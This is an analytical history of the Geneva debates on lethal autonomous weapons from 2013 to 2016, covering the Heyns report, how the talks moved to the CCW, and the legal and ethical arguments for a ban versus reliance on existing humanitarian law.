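# How talks on autonomous weapons began in Geneva: the Heyns report and the expert meetings of 2013–2016

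## How autonomous weapons reached the agenda in Geneva

Diplomats came to discuss autonomous weapons as weapon systems that select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has switched them on. Armed drones are different because their crews still choose the target and fire, even if they sit thousands of kilometres away. Campaigners call autonomous weapons "killer robots"; the official term is lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). States first debated the subject on 30 May 2013, at the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva. Within six months they had moved it to another Geneva forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The parties to that treaty held three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016, and in December 2016 they set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE).

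### The treaty and its rules

The CCW, which dates from 1980, aims to ban or restrict weapons that cause soldiers needless suffering or that strike civilians and soldiers alike. Its bans are in attached protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon, and a state that joins chooses which protocols to accept, with a minimum of two. By 2013 there were five protocols, covering fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and the explosive remnants of war. A ban on autonomous weapons would most naturally have been a sixth. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, the convention had 123 parties in 2016. They included all five permanent members of the Security Council.

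The parties decide by consensus, which means a proposal passes only if no party objects. Powerful states can take part without the risk of being outvoted, but the same rule slows work under the treaty. Human Rights Watch (2013) told the parties that November that it had spent several years asking for a mandate just to discuss incendiary weapons and possible changes to a protocol then more than thirty years old. States that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions outright gave up on the CCW and concluded separate treaties, in 1997 and 2008, without several of the largest military powers.

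The best argument for using the CCW was Protocol IV. In 1995 the parties agreed to forbid the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any state had used such a weapon in war. This was the obvious precedent for early action on autonomous weapons, and Pakistan and the UN's disarmament chief, Angela Kane, both invoked it in 2013. The precedent is limited, however, because Protocol IV does not forbid states to develop blinding lasers, and it concerns a device with a single, easily described effect, whereas engineers can add autonomy to many kinds of weapon. Christof Heyns, the jurist whose 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council opened the debate, conceded that autonomous systems might be harder to restrict than other weapons because they combine several technologies, many of which have other uses.

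The CCW is based on international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Two of that law's rules come up in nearly every argument about autonomous weapons. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at lawful targets, never at civilians. Proportionality forbids attacks that would cause excessive harm to civilians compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. Commanders must use judgment to apply proportionality because there is no formula for weighing lives against a bridge or an ammunition dump.

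The Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907, protects people under the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience in situations for which no treaty has a specific rule. Heyns read the clause as a prohibition on weapons that offend the public conscience. Lawyers dispute how much it can forbid by itself.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires a state party that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state conducts this Article 36 review itself and does not have to disclose the outcome. The process relies on good faith, and Heyns called it "internal introspection, not external inspection". The United States is not a party to the protocol but conducts its own reviews.

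### From a call for experts to a debate

Heyns's predecessor, Philip Alston, had already raised the subject in a 2010 report to the United Nations General Assembly, part of which dealt with robotic weapons. Both men served as Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an independent expert who reports to the UN on unlawful killings. One of Alston's examples was the SGR-1, a gun tower that South Korea was testing in the demilitarised zone. Human commanders made the decision to fire, but according to media reports the machine could also fire on its own.

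Alston wanted the Secretary-General to convene a group of soldiers, officials, lawyers, philosophers, scientists and developers to consider how to hold robotic weapons to safety standards at least as high as those for comparable manned systems, how to test them before deployment, and how to build in recorders so that investigators could trace unlawful killings. He added only at the end the question of whether anyone should ever fully automate lethal force. His proposals aimed to make the technology comply with the law, and he thought robots might even help armies comply better. Little came of the proposal. When Heyns reported three years later, no UN body had yet reviewed the subject, according to Wareham (2013), in *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*.

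Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch was by then coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Seven organisations had founded the coalition in New York on 19 October 2012, a month before Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, their report against such weapons. The Campaign launched publicly in London on 22 and 23 April 2013, beginning with a conference for campaigners. Article 36, a British organisation that shares its name with the treaty provision, reported about 65 campaigners from 30 organisations in *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London* (2013); the Campaign's press release gives 60 people from 33. The next day, the Campaign held a news conference, brought a talking robot to Parliament Square and briefed members of both Houses. At the briefing, Lord West, a retired admiral, said he found the idea of artificial intelligence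 doing the targeting "quite abhorrent".

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots demanded much more than Alston had proposed. Its *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) called for a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using these weapons, by international treaty and by national law. Nine organisations sat on the Campaign's steering committee, including Human Rights Watch, Article 36, the Nobel Women's Initiative and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scientists, ethicists and lawyers. Several members had worked on the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, and they were familiar with diplomacy in Geneva. They had given Heyns input while he was writing his report, and they briefed diplomats from thirteen countries four days before the Campaign's launch. The UN posted the report online on 26 April, three days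 after the launch.

The Council debated the report on 30 May. Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013) gives the number of states that spoke as twenty-four, while Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2014) gives twenty. The lower figure matches the Campaign's transcripts of the UN webcast, in which nineteen states spoke for themselves and Argentina spoke for the Latin American and Caribbean group. The European Union and the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation also made statements.

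Nobody opposed further discussion. Pakistan wanted a ban, while Cuba and Sierra Leone backed Heyns's proposal for a moratorium until states agreed on an international framework. Only the United Kingdom said it opposed a ban, arguing that existing law was sufficient. Most others voiced concern, asked questions or called for more study.

Wareham's 2014 report lists Brazil, France, Pakistan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States as having called on 30 May 2013 for the CCW to take up the subject. The transcripts confirm this only for France and Brazil. France called the CCW the appropriate forum because it would bring legal, technical and military expertise together. Brazil suggested that a future regime could be placed under the CCW, but insisted that the Council should also consider the matter from its own perspective. Pakistan mentioned the CCW only to cite its Protocol IV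 as a precedent, and Switzerland supported the panel of experts that Heyns had proposed. The British and American delegates wanted the subject out of the Council, but neither named another forum, though the American asked for one with "a primary focus on international humanitarian law issues". There was broad pressure to move the discussion out of the Council, but no agreement yet on where it should go.

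In his closing remarks, Heyns described autonomous weapons as an issue for both disarmament and human rights bodies, according to UN Geneva's summary, *Human Rights Council Holds Dialogue on Extrajudicial and Summary Executions*.

The Council followed neither of Heyns's two main recommendations. He had asked it to call on all states to declare national moratoria on the testing, production, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of these weapons, and to invite the High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene a high-level panel that would publish a report within a year. The *Report of the Human Rights Council on its twenty-third session* (2013) lists twenty-six resolutions, none with a title that concerns autonomous weapons. Sweden, which traditionally drafts the resolution on the Special Rapporteur's work, explained during the debate that the next one was due in 2014.

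The UN Human Rights Council's *Mandate of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2014), adopted without a vote on 26 June 2014, covers Heyns's report on autonomous weapons in only one paragraph, which notes it and two of his other reports "with appreciation" and invites states to give their recommendations due consideration. It does not call for moratoria or set up a panel. Heyns had asked the Council that month to "remain seized" of the issue, in a passage reproduced by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014). Brazil and Pakistan agreed with him. *Killer robots in the 26th Human Rights Council* (2014), published by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, reports that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States answered that weapons should be discussed in disarmament forums.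 By then the CCW had already held its first meeting on autonomous weapons.

### How France got a mandate

Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, a French ambassador, took the subject to the CCW, whose annual meeting he was due to chair in November 2013. France had told the Council in May that it neither possessed nor intended to acquire robotic weapons able to fire independently, and that humans must keep their role in the decision to open fire.

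The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, met in New York in October, and France used the session to prepare a proposal. On 8 October it asked for "an appropriate disarmament forum". Two weeks later a French representative told a meeting organised by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that France was consulting other states and would propose a mandate in November, according to the Campaign's *Campaigning at the UN in New York* (2013). On 30 October France, speaking as chair of the coming CCW meeting, said that the convention met the criteria for such a forum.

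Sixteen states raised autonomous weapons in the First Committee that month, nine of them for the first time. In the extracts in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *More states speak out at UN* (2013), eight of the sixteen name the CCW as a place for the discussion, and India, which affirmed its commitment to the convention, might be a ninth. Others, such as Costa Rica, Ireland and South Africa, expressed concern or asked for talks without choosing a venue. The extracts therefore do not fully support Wareham's later statement that all sixteen had supported taking the topic to the CCW. The eight included Switzerland, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States, none of which had named the CCW as the venue in May. Greece chose the CCW for much the same reason France had given in May, that it could bring together the diplomatic, legal and military expertise the issue required.

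The United States supported talks "if the mandate is right". It wanted an "informal, exploratory discussion", and the talks that followed broadly fit that description.

### The mandate of 15 November 2013

Simon-Michel put forward a draft on Monday 11 November, during informal consultations before the CCW's annual meeting, and the parties adopted an amended version at the meeting that Friday. The two-sentence text instructs the chair to convene a "four-day informal Meeting of Experts" in May 2014 and to report on it afterwards. The draft had provided for three days. *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (Gandenberger, 2013) describes the week's drafting, including who cared about which words.

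"Informal" meant that the meeting could not negotiate or bind anyone. Outside specialists would give presentations and delegations would respond. The task was to "discuss the questions" the technology raised, and the text included no goal for the discussion. States could therefore treat the meeting as a first step toward a treaty or as a discussion with no follow-up, depending on what they wanted.

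Delegates argued over the mandate's description of the subject as "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". Cuba wanted to delete "emerging technologies", but Israel and the United States refused. China then proposed adding "existing" technologies, which also failed. The word "emerging" probably mattered because it let states argue that the talks concerned only future weapons, not ones they already had. In May the American delegate had told the Council that some weapons already in service met Heyns's basic definition, and gave as examples the Aegis and Patriot air defences, which can engage incoming aircraft and missiles in an autonomous mode under human supervision.

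The mandate did not define lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). At the 2016 meeting, at least sixteen states, including the United States, affirmed that LAWS did not yet exist. That is consistent with the American statement of 2013 only if LAWS are narrower than the weapons Heyns had described. ICRAC objected to the word "lethal" in the draft mandate because it would exclude non-lethal weapons that also choose their own targets.

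India secured added wording that placed the discussion in the context of the convention's "objectives and purposes". This tied the talks to conventional weapons and humanitarian law but left open whether a new protocol was needed. Supporters of restrictions could argue that the convention exists to restrict weapons and should therefore restrict autonomous ones. Opponents could argue that it restricts only weapons with unacceptable effects, so states should wait until someone had demonstrated such effects.

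Finally, the chair was to report "under his own responsibility", though "objectively reflecting the discussions held". No state had to approve his report, so none could veto a sentence in it. This allowed Simon-Michel to list a pre-emptive ban among the possible ways forward in 2014, which states might have removed if they had negotiated the text. However, the report did not commit any state to anything.

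This looseness follows from the consensus rule. As Wareham pointed out, a single objection would have blocked the mandate, and until the Friday nobody could be certain that it would pass. Cuba and China had failed to get the wording they wanted, and China, Russia and Belarus had asked unsuccessfully for different dates. Any of these states could have blocked the mandate, but none did, presumably because a short discussion without consequences would do them little harm. A mandate to negotiate would have been harder for them to accept. The mandate also covered only one meeting, so each further round needed a new decision, and every November a single state would again be able to end the talks.

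### What the change of forum did

The Human Rights Council can adopt resolutions by majority vote. On 29 May 2013, the day before Heyns spoke, it adopted a resolution on Syria by 36 votes to 1, with 8 abstentions. Under the CCW's consensus rule, Venezuela, which cast the one vote against, could have blocked it. The Council could therefore conceivably have called for moratoria over the objections of the states most likely to build autonomous weapons, but its resolution would not have bound them. A CCW protocol binds the states that accept it, but it can be adopted only if the likely builders do not object.

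The change of forum also narrowed the subject. The Council is concerned with the right to life wherever states kill, including in policing. In May Heyns had warned that repressive governments might turn autonomous weapons on their opponents at home, where human rights law alone applies. The CCW deals with weapons of war, so police use of such weapons is at best a side issue in a discussion about its objectives and purposes. Austria and Brazil saw the problem and said in November that work in the CCW should not keep other UN bodies from acting. At least seven states still brought up human rights law at the first CCW meeting, though the main legal questions there concerned distinction, proportionality and the review of new weapons.

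In return, the talks drew participants who might otherwise have stayed away. The United States got the forum it had asked for, one that included states with autonomous capabilities and people with military and technical expertise. Between December 2013 and March 2014, the US Naval War College, the London institute Chatham House and the International Committee of the Red Cross, among others, held expert meetings to prepare; 21 states sent people to the Red Cross meeting. When the CCW meeting opened in May, the UN unit that supports the convention counted 87 states and called it a record turnout. Wareham counted 86, including 12 observers.

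The parties renewed the mandate in November 2014, and in November 2015 they agreed on a third meeting despite what Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning, and killer robots* (2015) called "widely divergent views". Michael Biontino, the German ambassador who had run the technical session for Simon-Michel in 2014, chaired the second and third meetings. Unlike the first two, the third meeting could agree on recommendations to the review conference of December 2016. The United Nations' *Final report* (2017) records that the conference then created the GGE.

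| Meeting | Chair | Length | States | What the mandate added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–16 May 2014 | Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, France | 4 days | 87 attended (UN support unit's count; the Campaign's is 86) | First mandate: discussion, and a report in the chair's own name |
| 13–17 April 2015 | Michael Biontino, Germany | 5 days | 88 or 90 attended (counts differ) | One more day; otherwise the same terms |
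| 11–15 April 2016 | Michael Biontino, Germany | 5 days | 67 had stated a view since 2013 (the Campaign's count) | Power to agree, by consensus, on recommendations to the December 2016 review conference |

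## The case for stopping the weapons before they are used

Heyns (2013) described his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* as "a call for pause". He called the weapons lethal autonomous robotics (LARs), and a weapon could still count as one even if a human supervisor could override it. Robots often decide in nanoseconds, he wrote in paragraph 41, and a supervisor who cannot see the basis for a decision is out of the loop in practice.

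Heyns thought nobody had yet deployed a robot with full lethal autonomy, and he wanted states to act before anyone did. He gave five main reasons, some much stronger than others.

### Control is easiest early

Governments able to build LARs said they had no current plans to use them, but in paragraphs 29 to 34 Heyns explained why this did not reassure him. States had first used both aeroplanes and drones in war only for surveillance, and ruled out attacking with them, until the advantage became too tempting. He also borrowed a dilemma from David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Before engineers develop a technology, nobody knows enough about its risks to regulate it well, but afterwards the people who have it and profit from it resist control. An arms race would make this worse, and so would early investment, because forecasts that LARs will become important attract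 the money needed to develop them.

This is a good argument for talking early, but it gives little guidance on what to decide. If the risks are unknown beforehand, so are the benefits, and a permanent prohibition might rule out something useful. There may also be no clear moment when autonomous weapons are first used. Heyns conceded in paragraphs 48 and 49 that robotics advances in small steps and that clear dividing lines are hard to find. Heyns (2017) already described borderline cases, and expected fully autonomous weapons to be in use soon unless states collectively decided otherwise.

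### Distance may make force easier to use

Paragraphs 57 to 62 concern the decision to go to war. People hesitate to fight because they do not want to die, lose relatives or kill, and Heyns feared that these inhibitions would weaken on the side that owned robots. Voters might stop paying attention, leaving governments to treat force as a financial or diplomatic question. He was suspicious of the claim that unmanned systems replace ground troops at lower cost, because if the public would not support an invasion, the alternative to sending robots might be to use no force at all.

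Heyns considered the objection that, by the same reasoning, one would also have to condemn smart bombs and anything else that makes war less bloody. He replied that lowering a soldier's risk differs in kind from removing it, because a side that risks only money is no longer really fighting a war. This reply also applies to remotely piloted drones, whose pilots are already out of danger. LARs differ from those drones in that they can operate without a communication link, and more of them can be deployed because they need fewer people. Heyns added that fewer deaths in each conflict could still mean more deaths overall if conflicts became more frequent. This remains a forecast, and he had no figures to support it.

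Nils Melzer, a lawyer at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, disputed the forecast at the first CCW meeting in May 2014. According to Wareham, he said that other means of warfare also lower the attacker's risk, and that states have a legal duty to settle disputes peacefully whatever weapons they own. ICRAC (2014), the scientists' group in the Campaign, answered that no critic expected the weapons to change the law. Critics worried that leaders would use force more readily if they could do so covertly and without casualties to explain at home. ICRAC's argument is stronger, since we can infer little about how often states will fight from their legal duty not to.

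### Could a robot obey the law?

Heyns made his largest concessions to the other side on compliance with international humanitarian law. He wrote in paragraph 54 that robots would typically not act out of revenge, panic or fear, and would not torture anyone unless somebody programmed them to. They can also leave a digital trail for investigators. A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a civilian may fire to stay alive, whereas a robot can move closer and "shoot second". In paragraph 65, Heyns even allowed that states might have an obligation to use LARs if they could be made to comply better than soldiers do.

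Heyns doubted that robots could make some of the judgments needed in war. A robot would have trouble recognising that a soldier is wounded or about to surrender. In a counter-insurgency, often only a person's conduct shows that he is a fighter, and someone has to interpret it. Proportionality is harder still to judge, because the military value of a target keeps changing during a conflict and lawyers explain the rule with phrases such as "common sense" and "good faith". Heyns thought it was not yet clear whether programmers could turn these ideas into code.

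In paragraph 74, Heyns concludes that lethal autonomous robots (LARs) might comply with international humanitarian law in some settings and fail to in others. They might comply if they only return fire on a traditional battlefield, but might not if they have to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), published five months earlier, left no such middle ground. It concluded that fully autonomous weapons "would be incapable" of meeting the legal standards. It argued that telling a frightened civilian from a threatening combatant requires understanding human intentions, which a robot could not do. This is a prediction about what engineers can build, so it is the part of the case that technical progress is most likely to prove wrong. Heyns's more cautious claim is easier to defend but supports less. If compliance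 depends on the setting, the natural remedy is to restrict where and against what commanders may use the weapons. Heyns did put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to deploy them, and said in paragraph 109 that it should be heavy.

### Who answers for an unlawful killing?

A robot has no moral agency, so there is no point in punishing it. In paragraphs 75 to 81, Heyns considered who could be held responsible instead, including programmers, manufacturers, commanders and political leaders. Commanders are liable for a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known of the plan and did nothing to stop it, or failed to punish it afterwards. Heyns questioned whether a commander would understand a LAR's programming well enough to be held liable on this basis. Suing the manufacturer would place the burden on victims, who would have to bring the case from abroad and often could not afford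 it. If none of these people can suitably be held responsible, killings by LARs would go unpunished, and Heyns thought that states should then regard the weapons as unlawful.

Human Rights Watch (2015) presented *Mind the Gap*, a report on this accountability gap, at the second CCW meeting. The report concluded that programmers, manufacturers and military personnel could all escape liability for unlawful deaths.

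The most direct answer had come a year earlier from Thilo Marauhn, a lawyer at the University of Giessen. In Wareham's account, he told the 2014 meeting that the issue was primarily command and control, and that the decisive moment for assigning responsibility was "the launching of the attack". He said that anyone who had programmed, commanded or supervised the weapon would remain subject to the law.

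ICRAC agreed that someone can be held to account at launch, but denied that the final decision is made then. After launch, the machine still has to select what to attack. The people who sent it cannot anticipate every situation it will encounter or predict what it will do there, even if it works exactly as designed. ICRAC suggested that responsibility gradually passes from humans to machines along with control.

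Marauhn's rule works well for a reckless commander who sends a weapon into a town knowing that it cannot recognise civilians. ICRAC's reply raises a harder case, in which the commander had good reason to expect a lawful attack but the machine killed a family anyway, and possibly nobody has committed a crime. At the meeting, Australia raised the comparison with guided missiles. There may be no crime when one of those goes astray either, but states do not ban them for that reason. The gap in responsibility looks like a matter of degree. The more decisions are left to a weapon after launch, the more deaths there will be for which no individual is to blame.

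Heyns also suggested ways to close the accountability gap. States could assign responsibility before each use, split it among several people, or require robots to carry recorders and have all footage reviewed whenever one uses lethal force. They could also amend the rules on command responsibility or rely more on the responsibility of the state itself. If these measures worked, the gap would be a reason to regulate the weapons rather than ban them.

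### Should a machine decide to kill at all?

In paragraphs 89 to 97, Heyns asked his readers to assume that LARs obey the law and save lives on average, and then to consider whether it would still be wrong to let them decide whom to kill, including enemy fighters. He called this "an overriding consideration" because, if the answer is yes, no level of technical competence can justify deployment. Better sensors and new liability rules would not remove the objection, because the machine would still not be human.

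Heyns argued that a person has to make the decision to use lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost. Machines, he wrote, "lack morality and mortality" and so cannot do this. He cited the Martens Clause and a rule in the Hague Convention that a person must command combatants. He also cited the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that humanitarian law implicitly requires a person to make the decision to kill, so any death without such a decision is arbitrary.

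Others put the point in terms of dignity. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2014) recorded the view that how people are killed matters even when they are lawful targets. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, from Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, added that a machine could not understand the value of a life or what its loss means. ICRAC (2014) extended the objection to non-lethal force, arguing that machines that decide to coerce people also offend human dignity.

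The trouble with this argument is that it would forbid even a weapon that killed fewer civilians than frightened soldiers do. Some people would then die for the sake of the principle without having been asked. At a 2014 meeting, the United States asked how a reduction in civilian casualties would affect the ethical calculus. Wareham reports that Matthew Waxman of Columbia Law School warned at the same meeting that a pre-emptive ban could have moral downsides of its own.

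Heyns partly answered this in paragraph 97, arguing that soldiers are capable of depravity but also of mercy beyond what the law requires, while a machine calibrated to the legal minimum will never exceed it. But this is a claim about results, so evidence could refute it, and he had already assumed for the sake of argument that the robots save lives. He held to the principle itself even if that meant more deaths. His position is consistent, but it will persuade mainly those who already share it.

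It is also unclear what counts as the decision to kill. Heyns acknowledged in paragraph 40 that humans would still set a LAR's goals and switch it on. An artillery officer who orders fire on a position does not consider each life either, and Heyns asked for deliberation only where it is feasible. The objection stands if the decision is the machine's later choice of target, as ICRAC thinks. It is much weaker if the decision is the launch, as Marauhn's rule implies, because a human made that decision.

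### A pause or a ban

In 2013 Heyns called for national moratoria rather than a ban. Under paragraph 113, the moratoria were to cover "at least" seven activities, from testing, production and assembly through to use, and last until states had agreed on an international framework, which might prohibit LARs or only regulate them. In paragraph 114 he gave the high-level panel, whose members would include roboticists, soldiers and philosophers, a year to assess the technology and existing law and propose such a framework.

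The seven activities don't include research and development, although Heyns listed both in paragraph 103 among those that arms treaties typically restrict. He probably left them out because of the overlap with civilian robotics and the value of free scientific inquiry, both of which he had discussed. The omission meant that a company could have designed a LAR during the moratorium but not tested it. Heyns also used the word "moratorium" loosely, praising the United States' 2012 directive as a form of one even though it allows LARs that have gone through certain approval procedures.

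Heyns's choice of a pause fits how he framed his overriding consideration, as a question states still had to answer. If he had been certain that machines must never decide to kill, he would have had no reason to let the prohibition lapse once a framework was in place.

Human Rights Watch had already called in *Losing Humanity* for the treaty ban that the Campaign later demanded. That ban would be permanent and would cover development, which Heyns had left open. The difference mattered because a moratorium could attract people who rejected a ban. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who thought such weapons might one day behave better than soldiers, told the 2014 meeting that a ban was premature but he supported a moratorium.

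Heyns later moved closer to the campaigners. After the 2014 meeting he said that the international community should limit how much control over force humans may delegate to machines, according to *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems* (2014), published by ICLA, a law institute at the University of Pretoria. In February 2016 he and Maina Kiai, the Special Rapporteur on freedom of assembly, recommended in a report to the Human Rights Council that "autonomous weapons systems that require no meaningful human control should be prohibited." The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots pointed out that UN reports in 2013 and 2014 had asked only for a moratorium.

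One can read only so much into the change, because the report dealt with the management of public assemblies, where human rights law restricts force more tightly than the law of armed conflict does. But the quoted sentence is general, and Austria drew the CCW's attention to it that April.

### The states that called for a ban

Five states called for a ban at the May 2014 meeting. By the end of 2016 the number was 19.

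| When | States added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Holy See, Pakistan | 5 |
| By the start of 2016 | Bolivia, Ghana, State of Palestine, Zimbabwe | 9 |
| April 2016 | Algeria, Chile, Costa Rica, Mexico, Nicaragua | 14 |
| December 2016 | Argentina, Guatemala, Panama, Peru, Venezuela | 19 |

The December figure appears in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban* (2016) and in a statement by Human Rights Watch (2016). Human Rights Watch coordinates the Campaign, so these sources are not independent, but the figure is consistent with the 14 names that Wareham lists for April and with a later Campaign summary, in which the group grows from nine to 19 during the year. The Campaign does not seem to have inflated the list, since it left out Zambia, which had said in April only that a ban must be "on the table".

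Twelve of the 19 are Latin American. Pakistan is the only one with nuclear weapons. The United States, Israel, the United Kingdom and South Korea, whose weapons Heyns had given as examples of growing autonomy, are not on the list. The list kept growing slowly, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities CCW November 2019* (2020) puts the number at 30 in October 2019.

Several early supporters relied on the moral argument. Ecuador found it unacceptable to leave life-and-death decisions to such weapons, and asked who would be responsible for war crimes. The Holy See feared that war would become dehumanised and "too easy". Cuba said in 2016 that machines must never decide to take human lives.

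Pakistan made the broadest case. It agreed that the weapons were unethical, could not comply with humanitarian law and would leave an "accountability vacuum", and it also argued that they threatened international security. It said that states that could attack without risking their own soldiers would go to war more readily, and that the result would be "one-sided killing". Other states would have to respond, leading to an unchecked arms race, and their counter-measures might include nuclear weapons, Wareham reports.

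This argument would hold even if engineers built a robot that obeyed every rule, because a lawful weapon can still destabilise relations between states. One would also expect it from a country that might face a better-equipped opponent. India shared some of the concern. It warned that a few states would gain an advantage and be more inclined to use force, but it did not call for a ban. An arms race gives states a reason to agree on limits, but it also makes them reluctant to give up a weapon that a rival may be building in secret.

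### The blinding-laser precedent

Supporters of a ban repeatedly cited Protocol IV, on blinding lasers. Ecuador called it an "excellent example" in 2014. The Holy See cited it as proof that states must act before a technology spreads, and Costa Rica said in 2016 that states should prohibit autonomous weapons "before they are built", as they had done with the lasers. Egypt, also in 2016, asked why it was difficult to ban the weapons if everyone agreed that they did not exist.

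The precedent, Protocol IV, does not cover development, so Costa Rica and the Campaign were asking for more than it contains. The line between legal and illegal weapons would also be harder to draw than it was for lasers. Heyns described the British Taranis drone prototype as able to find and identify targets by itself but needing permission to attack them. A change of software or orders could make such a weapon illegal, and an inspector might see no difference. Armed forces would also be giving up more than they did with lasers, because autonomous weapons react faster than people and keep working when an enemy cuts their communications.

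The United Kingdom objected in April 2016 that it was "too soon to ban something we cannot define". According to Wareham, Gro Nystuen, an invited expert, told the same meeting that negotiators usually settle the definition of a weapon at the end of treaty talks, and that treaties do not define every weapon exhaustively. Her point answers the objection about timing, but it does not show that states could find a workable definition.

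By the second half of 2016, Human Rights Watch was telling the CCW that negotiations could aim at an obligation to keep meaningful human control over each attack, although it still preferred a ban in the form of a sixth protocol. Under such an obligation, states would need to agree on what meaningful human control requires, rather than define the forbidden weapon.

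## The case for relying on existing law

States that opposed a ban argued that the law of armed conflict already governs every weapon, including future ones. They said a state that follows this law will reject any autonomous weapon its forces could not use lawfully, and that a ban would lead to more civilian deaths if autonomy makes attacks more accurate. The U.S. Delegation (2015) made this case most fully, in a statement to the second CCW meeting. The United Kingdom and Israel took similar positions, and in 2016 Australia, the Netherlands and Turkey also said existing humanitarian law was sufficient, Wareham reports.

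These states differed in how much freedom they wanted. The Netherlands announced in 2016 that it did not support deploying weapons that lack meaningful human control, and promised to review this policy in five years. But it would not support a moratorium.

### What the law already forbids

The U.S. delegation started from the principle that a weapon is lawful unless the law prohibits it, and said that no provision of humanitarian law specifically prohibits or restricts autonomy. It argued that lawyers should therefore reject an autonomous weapon on the same three grounds as any other: if its intended use would inflict superfluous injury, if it is inherently indiscriminate, or if it belongs to a class that the law specifically bans.

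A weapon that passes this test may still be unlawful to use in a particular place. The British delegate said in 2014 that if autonomous weapons could not comply with humanitarian law, their unrestricted use would be unlawful, but commanders might still use one under close human oversight where no civilians were present. The delegate added that nobody knew whether such weapons could ever comply, and that the technology "is not there and may never be".

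Pakistan rejected the premise. It told the same meeting that these were "not an ordinary weapon used by humans" but "a killing machine", and that applying the same principles to them was "highly debatable". In 2016, Brazil added that Additional Protocol I seems to concern the actions of human beings, and Norway that many core rules presume human judgment. The United States' answer was that weapon systems "don't make decisions". They match what their sensors detect against criteria that people have set, so there are still people for the law to govern. This argument is convincing for a missile built to home in on one type of radar, but less convincing for a machine that spends days in a town with criteria as loose as "enemy fighter".

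Some states thought existing law was already strict. Sweden said in 2014 that humanitarian law effectively ruled out using autonomous weapons at that stage, although technical progress might change this. Belarus doubted that having relevant law could settle anything. Wareham reports its delegate saying that if it did, states might as well disband the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's main forum for negotiating arms treaties. The history of the CCW supports Belarus, since the general rules of war already applied to blinding lasers when states decided to ban them.

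The United States also denied that the Martens Clause, with its appeal to humanity and public conscience, outlaws autonomous weapons as a category. It accepted that the clause was relevant to the ethical discussion and might point to customs that were still forming, but it warned against confusing what is illegal with what is morally undesirable. In 2014 it had argued that if public opinion decided the matter, the law would change whenever opinion did, and that people often denounce new weapons. The ICRC replied that the International Court of Justice had found the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in technology. The court's finding shows that the clause has legal force, but not that it forbids autonomous weapons.

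### The legal panel of 2014

All three lawyers on the first legal panel of the May 2014 meeting thought autonomous weapons were not inherently illegal. Nils Melzer called existing law "adequate" and pointed out that soldiers can use any weapon unlawfully. He thought autonomous weapons had great potential for avoiding abuses that people commit out of emotion. He still wanted governments to draw up guidance for Article 36 reviews and to seek agreement on ethical limits.

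Matthew Waxman went further, calling "radical proposals such as a ban" unnecessary and inappropriate. He challenged the idea that compliance with humanitarian law inherently requires human judgment, and warned that a rule requiring meaningful human control could cast doubt on many weapons already in service. He recommended more transparency, with states sharing their best practices for reviewing weapons.

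Marco Sassòli of the University of Geneva conceded that computers could not yet distinguish civilians from combatants, but thought one could assume they would some day. He argued that only human beings can be inhumane and that a robot would not commit rape. He also considered predictability essential.

Heather Roff of ICRAC answered that rape is often state policy, so removing a soldier's emotions would not necessarily prevent it. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch noted that other legal experts disagreed with the panel. The ICRC said the presentations rested on "many assumptions and unknowns" and asked whether "not inherently illegal" meant only that the weapons were not illegal in all circumstances. If so, the panel had agreed on little, because a weapon can be lawful in an empty desert and still be unlawful almost everywhere armies would want to use it.

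### Can reviews catch unlawful weapons?

For existing law to be enough, states must apply it before a weapon reaches the battlefield. This is the purpose of an Article 36 review, which each state conducts itself. The United Kingdom said in 2016 that no pre-emptive ban was needed if states ensured that weapons "can be used lawfully before being sanctioned for use". The US statement *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (Meier, 2016) proposed that the parties start work on a non-binding document describing a comprehensive review, with the policy, technical, legal and operational practices that states could adopt. It presented this as an interim step and said that such a document would not endorse the development of LAWS.

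The proposal had the advantage of not requiring a definition of LAWS, because states would apply the same review to every weapon. It could also have improved practice in countries with little experience of reviewing weapons. Some states already did more than the law required. The Dutch committee of experts, for instance, considered ethical, social and political questions as well as legal ones.

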